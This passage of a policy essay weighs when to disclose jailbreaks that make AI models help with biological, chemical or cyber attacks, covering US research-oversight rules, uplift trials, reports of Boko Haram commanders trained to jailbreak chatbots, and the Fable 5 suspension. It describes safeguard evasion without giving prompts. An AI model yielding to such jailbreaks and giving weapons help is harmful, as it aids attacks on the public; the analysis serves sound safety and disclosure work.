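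No one has publicly linked an attack to either paper. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few groups could have used the methods and a secret programme might not be visible. There is some evidence that publication was useful, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later compiled an inventory of H5N1 mutations for surveillance laboratories to watch for. The board had far fewer options in 2012 than it would have had before the experiments. It could no longer ask for a safer design, and it had no working system of restricted access to recommend.

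### From lists of pathogens to a funding ban

The US government issued its first DURC policy in the same week as the board's second vote. It required funding agencies to review projects that involved any of 15 agents and toxins and might produce one of seven effects. A 2014 policy extended the duty to universities and other research institutions, which had to set up their own review committees. Wolinetz (2024), a former policy official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a Senate committee that each US policy had responded to the threat people perceived at the time.

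By then the main worry was moving from terrorism to laboratory accidents and pandemics, and the debate centred on gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which includes a lot of harmless work. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for some of these studies on influenza and two coronaviruses. Guidance issued in 2017 allowed funding to resume if a department first reviewed projects that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens.

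The 2024 policy combined these systems and covered many more agents. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July, according to Reason (2025), but officials missed the deadline for the new policy by more than ten months.

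The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaced the 2024 policy and its predecessors. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, whereas the older DURC rules mostly let risky work go ahead under conditions. Work on a biological agent falls under the ban if it aims to produce, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing one of the seven outcomes, and if the results could seriously harm society. An information hazard can count as such harm. The ban also covers research involving countries or entities of concern. The policy replaces the list of agents with a judgement about risk, so a researcher can't avoid review by choosing an unlisted pathogen.

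### Who attests and who reviews

Research that could produce one of the outcomes may still receive funding, but only after a review to make sure it won't become the prohibited kind. The lead researcher and the institution do most of this work.

| Step | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|
| State in writing whether the work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research | Lead researcher, with certification by a designated official at the institution | Before applying for funds |
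| Analyse risks and benefits, then write a risk mitigation plan | Lead researcher and an institutional committee of at least five experts | A first analysis before applying, and the full version before outside review |
| Recommend whether the agency should fund it | A single independent review body for the whole government | Within 90 days where practicable, or 30 for an expedited review |
| Check that the team is following the plan | The institutional committee | At least once a year |
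| Stop work and report if it may have become prohibited research | Lead researcher | Stop immediately and report within 24 hours |

A researcher who answers "no" at the first step avoids the outside review, unless the funding agency disagrees. The review body may audit up to 25% of these answers each year to discourage careless or false ones. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life-science funds. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the federal law against false claims, so a dishonest statement could lead to a fraud case.

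The policy addresses publication through the risk mitigation plan, whose safeguards may include telling a journal about the work before submitting a manuscript and other limits on sharing information. Once the agency awards the money, the researcher must follow the plan as a term of the grant. If a journal asks authors to flag such work, they must describe their precautions and any limits the funder imposed. But the policy only suggests that journals consider a stricter review, and it has no general test for which details to remove. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness agency, adds that the government doesn't intend the policy to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

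The new system does not yet appear to be operating. By early December 2026, no agency appeared to have announced the review body, which was due by October 18, or the guidance for institutions, which was due by November 17. An earlier passage of the same policy allows agencies 180 days for the guidance, which would run to January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, projects the agency has flagged will stay paused until both the review body and the guidance exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still told researchers to watch for the guidance.

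### Why work on a computer is mostly outside

The policy applies to research with biological agents, meaning microorganisms, toxins and other infectious material. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if software is used to design a new agent, unless the research involves an entity of concern. The rules take effect when someone proposes to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology and did not ban its use in hazardous projects.

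At the National Academies workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology gave a reason for drawing the line there. She argued that a design on a computer is a hypothesis and becomes dangerous only when someone turns it into a physical agent. Laboratory work is still difficult, and AI tools lack the data to carry out complex tasks such as making a highly transmissible virus.

The argument is weaker for a jailbroken chatbot, which may help someone make the molecule that a design tool only proposes. It might explain a laboratory method or find out why an experiment failed, and so reduce the obstacle that makes a computer design seem safe. Even so, the ban generally won't cover a team that jailbreaks a commercial model and does no work with microbes. A security firm with no federal life-science money also has no duty to carry out the reviews.

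### A jailbreak study under RAND's framework

RAND's framework fits jailbreaks better because it deals with information and covers AI in biology. The centre wrote it to decide what to publish from its own research, after finding that existing literature described the problem but gave institutions no procedure. The centre reviewed published work, consulted RAND experts and tested the framework's questions on invented scenarios and real projects.

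Suppose a university team wants to test whether it can jailbreak a chatbot into helping with a dangerous pathogen. Before the project is approved, the lead researcher completes the first part of the assessment, starting with whether the project is likely to create information hazards. A "no" would end this part, but here the answer is yes, because a successful test would produce a working prompt and dangerous answers. The researcher describes these hazards, and the organisation's leaders decide whether they are serious enough to be "of concern", with an independent review group if they need one. RAND's standard for "of concern" matches the DURC definition, including misuse with little or no modification.

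The team completes the second part within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint at the latest. By then it may know whether the jailbreak works and how good the answers are. It rates the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a level of risk. The summary of *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* lists four levels (no, some, major and critical risk), but a later chapter leaves out critical risk.

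If the jailbreak is universal and the developer hasn't fixed it, the team might rate the impact of releasing the prompt at 5 and the probability of misuse at 3, because using it takes no skill. A general account of the weakness might get a 3 for impact and a 2 for probability, which would put it in a less dangerous part of the matrix than the prompt. For high-risk work, RAND suggests continuing but limiting the release of sensitive methods or data, and stopping a project only in rare, extreme cases. The team could therefore finish its study, publish the general account and withhold the prompt and the answers.

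The team repeats both parts at the end of the project, and reviewers compare the new answers with the old ones. The probability rating for the prompt may fall if the developer has fixed the model by then, but it may not if the prompt also works on an open-weight model.

The ratings in this example are guesses, and a real team's would be partly guesses too. Nobody has good data on how often people misuse published jailbreaks, so two careful reviewers could easily differ by a point, which may be enough to change the recommendation. The framework is still useful because it makes reviewers write down what they disagree about. But its first part relies on the researcher's own judgement, so someone who doesn't recognise a hazard can pass it with one wrong answer.

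### How well the system has worked

In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity acknowledged that the earlier US policies on dual-use research of concern and pandemic pathogens had covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. It also acknowledged limited transparency and too little timely contact with researchers. The board thought the policies' scope was too narrow, and a fixed list of agents made it easy for a project to fall outside it.

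The new policy deals with that problem by widening the definition, which also makes it less clear. Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, and even some who favour tighter rules feared that its vague wording could confuse researchers about what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Secrecy has been another complaint, and in GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) the government's own auditors urged the health department to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces risk. The new review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which may help if agencies set the body up.

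The US government's power over this research comes mostly from federal funding. An institution that takes federal life-science funds must now check its privately funded projects as well and report the risky ones each year. Other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. Most jailbreak finders work for AI companies, security firms or themselves, so the threat of losing a biology grant would not influence them.

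Journals are the last check, and they have no common standard. In a joint 2003 statement, a group of editors accepted that they might sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefit. Valda Vinson, of *Science*, said at the National Academies workshop that journals "don't really have a good general solution." She said they usually expect authors to release their data and code, but make exceptions for biosecurity case by case. Editors consult several experts when a paper is borderline.

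Case-by-case judgement is defensible. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Lewis, told the workshop that a general threshold is hard to set because nobody can reliably predict how a design will perform or what an attacker will do with it. She also warned that withholding findings can slow preparation for the next pandemic. But editors see a paper only after the work is done, and they cannot stop a finder from posting a jailbreak within minutes on a preprint server, a code repository or a social media account.

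### Practices that could be carried over

The US rules would leave out most jailbreak research, but five practices from the life sciences don't depend on federal grants or on microbes.

One practice is to review work before it starts, because, as the bird flu dispute shows, few choices remain once a manuscript exists. A team planning to test a model's weapons safeguards can decide in advance who will see the answers, where it will store them and what it will publish if the test succeeds. It can also choose a safer design, such as testing for a harmless answer that the same safeguard blocks. Early review won't help when someone stumbles on a jailbreak, but organised testers know beforehand what they are looking for.

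Another is judgement by someone other than the finder. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when several people can each release the same information, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose five finders independently discover a jailbreak that should stay private, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they all accepted the decision of one reviewer who was just as likely to be wrong, the chance would be 10%. The reviewer also needs to be available. The NSABB's founders meant it to advise on difficult experiments when asked, but scientists and officials have rarely consulted it.

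Redaction lets researchers publish a finding while withholding the details that could help someone cause harm. It works best when those details are easy to separate from the finding, as the botulinum sequence was, and when few people have already seen them. Jailbreaks often meet the first condition, because a finder can describe a weakness in general terms and leave out the prompt. Whether they meet the second depends on how carefully the finder has handled the prompt before anyone decides what to publish.

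Vetted readers can see what the public version leaves out. This part of the 2011 plan failed, largely because nobody had built the system before the dispute began. It can work with preparation. In 2025, *Science* published a study of weaknesses in DNA-order screening, and readers must apply to see its most sensitive data. For a jailbreak, the natural readers would be other developers and government testers, who could check whether the same attack works elsewhere.

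Finally, the life sciences have no automatic release date. Google's Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, but nobody had to publish the botulinum sequence after 90 days if there was still no antitoxin. Researchers can instead tie release to a change in the danger, such as a working treatment or, for a jailbreak, a fix on every major model it affects. However, a secret with no end date may outlast its purpose because nobody looks at it again. Setting a date to review the decision would reduce that risk without committing anyone to publish. The 2026 policy similarly requires institutions to re-examine their mitigation plans every year.

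## How much harm would publishing such a jailbreak add?

A finder whose decision to publish depends on a change in the danger first has to judge how large the danger is. Publishing a working prompt adds harm if more people use it before the developer fixes the flaw, and if the AI's answers bring them closer to a weapon than the internet would. Researchers have tested the second condition on volunteers, mostly in biology. Nobody has measured the first, but a simple mathematical model shows which quantities matter.

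### Novices at a computer

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from problems that people can solve at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants worked on each problem with either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

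Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. That is about three and a half times as high, which is a large effect. The paper's summary says 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups.

On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

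AI made no clear difference on one long virus-design task. Participants had already received the main paper they needed, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's usual benefit came from finding the right literature. Mistakes in the instructions and some model refusals make the result hard to interpret.

Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. If people can get dangerous answers without a jailbreak, publishing one adds little harm. But the participants were answering test questions, and a classifier may allow a virology question that it would block as part of an open request for a weapon.

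### Novices in a laboratory

A weapon also has to be made, and the evidence that AI helps with that is weaker. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet with or without AI. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

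The models ran without safety classifiers, so the people using them got roughly the help a jailbreak would give. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

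The trial can't rule out a useful effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely for those models and users.

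The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they never had to join the steps into one process. But they had no human help, could not study outside the sessions, and had to stop after eight weeks.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, went through the participants' chat logs and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found another cause for the low success rate, which had first looked like proof that laboratory skill can't be learned from text.

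They looked at a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and 4 more were using the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

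Choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, and 2025 models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but it might not reach 41%, because the 29 people with a workable plan may also have been more able.

### Planning trials and the gap in chemistry

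In other trials, people write a plan and experts grade it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those given Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials, puts the gain at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4.

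A later trial used a different baseline, a model that anyone can already download. Reflection, an AI developer, asked novices to spend five hours planning the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either its own new model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the study was small and its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But the design suits a world with capable open models, because it measures what a new model adds to them.

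| Trial | Models | What it can show about weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | Whether AI gives novices knowledge and design skills they lack |
| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end | Whether AI helps novices carry out separate steps once they have a laboratory |
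| Anthropic, planning trials | Claude 4 models | Whether AI improves a written plan |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot | A 2024 version of Claude | Little, because it had eight participants and basic tasks |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam and Kimi K3 | Whether a new model improves a written plan more than an existing open one |

The two largest trials used models from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Both trials also tested novices, so they don't show how much a jailbroken model would help a trained biologist who lacks one piece of know-how. That person may be the more dangerous user.

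Researchers have studied AI help with chemical weapons far less than help with biological ones. Nearly all the trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* concern biology. One trial tested 30 experts using Claude 3, a model from 2024, on a mix of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and found no significant uplift. A finder whose jailbreak gives help with a nerve agent therefore has almost no experimental evidence to use. The biology results may not carry over, because chemical synthesis needs different skills and materials, and a chemical weapon does not spread from person to person.

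### Is hands-on skill still the bottleneck?

People who think the danger is already serious argue that others overrate tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also talked with three models from 2024 and judged that each gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA.

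Those conversations are good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about novices. An expert knows what to ask and notices a wrong answer, while many novices in the Active Site trial acted on bad advice. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can learn difficult chemistry, but not how many others tried and failed.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biosecurity tests into one score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores have clearly risen over successive generations of models, even though some newer models score lower because they refuse more questions. But SecureBio accepts that biological harm requires physical work, including getting materials and equipment and making a protocol succeed. A higher score is a reason to expect more help from a jailbroken model, though nobody yet knows how to convert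 it into a probability of attack.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trials partly support them. In Anthropic's small pilot, everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. More than half of Active Site's internet-only group taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Yet only about one in fifteen of that group finished all the core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials provided.

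Automation could make manual skill less important. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. An attacker would need access to such a laboratory, so access may replace skill as the obstacle.

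On this evidence, a jailbroken model gives real help with knowledge and planning. Its help with lab work was modest at best in 2025 and is probably greater now. Most people still lack the materials, equipment or patience to make a biological weapon, so most of those who copied a published prompt would never come close to making one. The harm from publication depends on the few who have everything else they need.

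### Where the reports of real misuse come from

The claim that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking comes from a single study. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, and Cambridge published her report in July 2026. The many news stories about her report don't independently confirm the claim.

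According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members told Juelich that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to their camps, provided laptops and taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Both main factions set up AI units, which answered questions passed up from lower ranks. They used the chatbots to refine explosives, troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. When a chatbot refused, trained users worked around the refusal, asked the outside trainers for help or switched accounts.

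*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) dates this use from 2024 to as recently as mid-2025. According to ADF Magazine, which covers African security, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so any account of later use may be second-hand.

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods work against newer safeguards, and she does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her evidence is what former fighters remembered and chose to tell her. It is still the most direct account of an armed group defeating safeguards, and the fighters described specific practical gains, such as more powerful bombs.

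The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich as saying that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". Some former members told her that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past. That is a reason for concern about biology and chemistry, but it isn't a case of AI misuse in either field.

Other reports provide weaker evidence. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes a test of safeguards in which federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got help from four leading chatbots. The imagined attacks were a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Police in Montreal allege that a teenager used AI in possibly planning a school attack, but the details remain secret, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a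 bomb”* (2026). In Pakistan, an investigating agency alleges that a teenager asked several chatbots how to produce methanol, a poisonous alcohol, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance*.

None of these cases shows a jailbroken model helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon intended for mass casualties. One reason may be that terrorists prefer simple methods. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Failed attempts may also leave no public trace, and companies and governments may keep quiet about the ones they catch.

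The fighters in the Boko Haram study learned to jailbreak from trainers who travelled between camps, and didn't need a researcher to publish anything. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private may be withholding it from amateurs while an organised group already has it or one that works just as well.

### A break-even model

A simple model can show when publishing early does less harm than staying silent. Suppose people who already know the jailbreak use it harmfully r times a month. They may have found it themselves or learned it privately. If the finder doesn't publish, the developer takes D₀ months to fix the model, and the number of harmful uses is:

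r × D₀

If the finder publishes the working prompt early, new users add s harmful uses a month. Publicity also makes the developer work faster, so the fix takes only D₁ months. The number of harmful uses is then:

(r + s) × D₁

Publishing early does less harm only if the second number is smaller:

(r + s) × D₁ < r × D₀

Subtracting r × D₁ from both sides gives:

s × D₁ < r × (D₀ − D₁)

The left side is the number of uses that publication adds before the fix, and the right side is the number it prevents by making the fix happen sooner.

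In this hypothetical example, existing users misuse the jailbreak once a month (r = 1), and a fix takes six months without publicity (D₀ = 6) or two weeks with it (D₁ = 0.5).

| | Many new users (s = 20) | Few new users (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses without publication | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Harmful uses with early publication | 21 × 0.5 = 10.5 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Uses that publication adds | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
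| Uses that publication prevents | 1 × 5.5 = 5.5 | 1 × 5.5 = 5.5 |
| Which does less harm? | Staying silent | Publishing early |

The break-even point is s = 11, so publishing does less harm only if it adds fewer than 11 uses a month.

If nobody else is using the jailbreak, r is zero and publishing the prompt can't reduce harm, however slow the developer is. The estimates of how often two people find the same software flaw and AISI's speed at finding new jailbreaks give only a rough idea of how large r might be.

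The example also favors publication by assuming that publicity makes the fix arrive twelve times sooner. If publicity only multiplied the chance of a fix by nearly two and a half, as Arora and colleagues found for software, and that chance stayed constant over time, a six-month wait would fall to about 2.4 months. Publishing would then do less harm only if new users added fewer than 1.5 uses for each existing one. If a developer would fix the model within a month of a private report, and publicity cut that to two weeks, publication would be justified only if s was below r.

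### Why high stakes don't settle it

It is tempting to argue that nobody should ever publish a jailbreak that could contribute to mass deaths. But suppose each harmful use causes an average harm of h. The comparison becomes:

h × (r + s) × D₁ < h × r × D₀

The harm per use, h, multiplies both sides, so it cancels. If publishing would cause fewer harmful uses than silence, it would do less harm whether each use does a thousand dollars of damage or kills a thousand people. A more severe jailbreak increases the danger of publishing the prompt and the danger of leaving the model unfixed by the same factor.

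Severity matters when harm has to be weighed against the loss to research. If a prompt is withheld, other researchers can't check the finding or build on it. Call that loss C. In the example with many new users, withholding the prompt prevents 4.5 harmful uses, so it is worth the loss to research if 4.5 × h is greater than C. C might be greater if the jailbreak gives only mildly harmful help, but if it gives serious help with a pandemic pathogen, h is so large that almost no loss to research could outweigh it. More severe harm therefore justifies a greater loss to research, once there is reason to think that withholding reduces harm.

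### What the model leaves out

The model counts every harmful use equally, but someone who copies a prompt from a website may be less capable than someone who found the jailbreak unaided. If each added use did a fifth as much harm, the 20 new uses in the example would count as 4. The total with publication would fall to 2.5, and publishing would do less harm. Added uses could also be more harmful than the others, because a trained biologist with a laboratory may have no talent for jailbreaking and need the published prompt. Severity still cancels out if all the harms grow in proportion, but the result depends heavily on how much harm an added use does relative to the others.

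It also assumes that new users arrive at a steady rate, so a quick fix prevents most of the added harm. But many people may try a published prompt on the first day and save the answers. If ten people did, a fix the next morning would be too late to stop them, and publication would already have added more uses than it could prevent in the example.

A third problem is that the fix covers only one developer's model. Suppose the jailbreak also works on a rival's model, which stays unfixed for six months after publication, and new users misuse it there a total of once a month. Those 6 uses raise the total in the example with few new users from 3 to 9, which is worse than silence. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, the added uses could continue indefinitely.

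Some of the omitted factors favour publication. For example, publishing pushes developers to fix later jailbreaks faster and helps researchers build safeguards.

The value of s also depends on what the finder publishes. A general description, or a notice that a serious report is pending, would add far fewer users than the working prompt. If a notice cut the wait from six months to three and added no users, the example would have 3 harmful uses. That is as few as in the better of the two publication cases, with much less risk if the guess about s was wrong.

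### How long does withholding help?

Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only while the model gives help that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, an attacker can download it, train away its refusals and do without the jailbreak.

That may not take long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses different measures and gives an average gap of about four months.

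The period starts when the closed model comes out, which may be well before anyone finds the jailbreak. If an open model catches up after 93 days and someone finds the jailbreak on day 60, keeping it secret helps for about another month. A jailbreak that also works on the developer's next, stronger model would be worth keeping secret for longer.

These figures measure general ability, and an open model could lag further behind in biology, especially if its maker removed dangerous material from the training data. The largest open models also need expensive computers, and removing their safeguards takes some skill. Someone who could paste a prompt into a chatbot might have neither the computers nor the skill. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate of how long secrecy helps.

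Progress in open-weight models also weakens the case for publishing early. Suppose that in the example an equally capable open model arrives after three months. Harmful uses after that no longer depend on the jailbreak, so staying silent leads to 3 uses that depend on it, instead of 6. Publishing early also leads to 3 if it brings few new users, so it no longer has an advantage over silence, and it still leads to 10.5 if it brings many. Rapid open-weight progress is a good reason not to keep a prompt secret for years, but it gives a finder no reason to publish in the first few weeks, when the closed model is still ahead and its developer is still working on a fix.

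## Is a cyber jailbreak different from a biological or chemical one?

The benefit of a period of secrecy depends partly on what people can do with the time. A hospital that learns of a new way into its network can usually close it, sometimes within days, but nobody can do the same for a population exposed to a new pathogen. A jailbreak that helps with hacking is therefore usually less dangerous to disclose than one that helps with a virus or a nerve agent, though the difference is shrinking as models get better at hacking.

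### Four points of comparison

| | Cyber | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people protect themselves once warned? | Often, by installing a patch or disconnecting a system | Very little without a vaccine or treatment | Very little, though hospitals can stock some antidotes |
| How fast? | Days to months | Months to years for a new vaccine | Antidotes have to reach patients soon after exposure |
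| How many honest users need the same knowledge? | Very many, including anyone who secures or debugs software | Many need the biology around it, but few need the most dangerous details | Many need general chemistry and toxicology, but few need to make a weapon |
| How long does the knowledge stay dangerous? | A specific flaw, until most users have patched it; hacking skill, much longer | As long as people lack immunity or a treatment | Indefinitely |

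Software has the great advantage that its owners can change it, but they don't always do so in time. Factories and hospitals often run old equipment that is hard to update, and an attack on a power grid or a medical device can kill people. Still, developing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually quickly, took most of a year to reach the public. A chemical attack would harm fewer people than a pandemic, but its victims would have much less time to get help.

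A stricter filter hurts honest users, who in cybersecurity often do exactly what an attacker does. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and only the client's permission separates this work from a crime. In its guide to the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic puts penetration testing and writing exploits in a "high-risk dual use" category, which it blocks until it can better identify legitimate users. It is less strict about searching for flaws that other widely available models can also find, because defenders need to find them to fix them.

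Anthropic was much stricter about biology. It launched the same model with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but it still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. These questions have honest uses. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic accepted that the restrictions would hinder such researchers because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. The two fields therefore differ more in how much damage one dishonest user could do than in how many honest users they have.

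Knowledge of how to attack software also goes out of date sooner. Once most users have installed a patch, instructions for exploiting the old flaw are worth little. Instructions for making a chemical weapon can stay useful for decades. German chemists discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938, and a Japanese cult killed people with it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

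The best-known dispute over a jailbreak concerned cybersecurity. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected.

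Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on the finding. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. This account comes from unnamed sources, and Amazon says it does not discuss such conversations. Coordinated disclosure would have started with a private report to Anthropic, but Axios describes only the calls to the government.

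On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official said. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

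### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. In its June 12 statement, it called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few simple flaws that were already known. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Three less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing that other models couldn't already provide.

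Anthropic concluded that the finding involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description fits the search for flaws better than the exploit. Anthropic's guide lists exploit development among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the safeguards had failed, even if the result was harmless.

The administration gave a much less detailed explanation. It cited national security and, as CNAS noted, attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that the government would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. An official added that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

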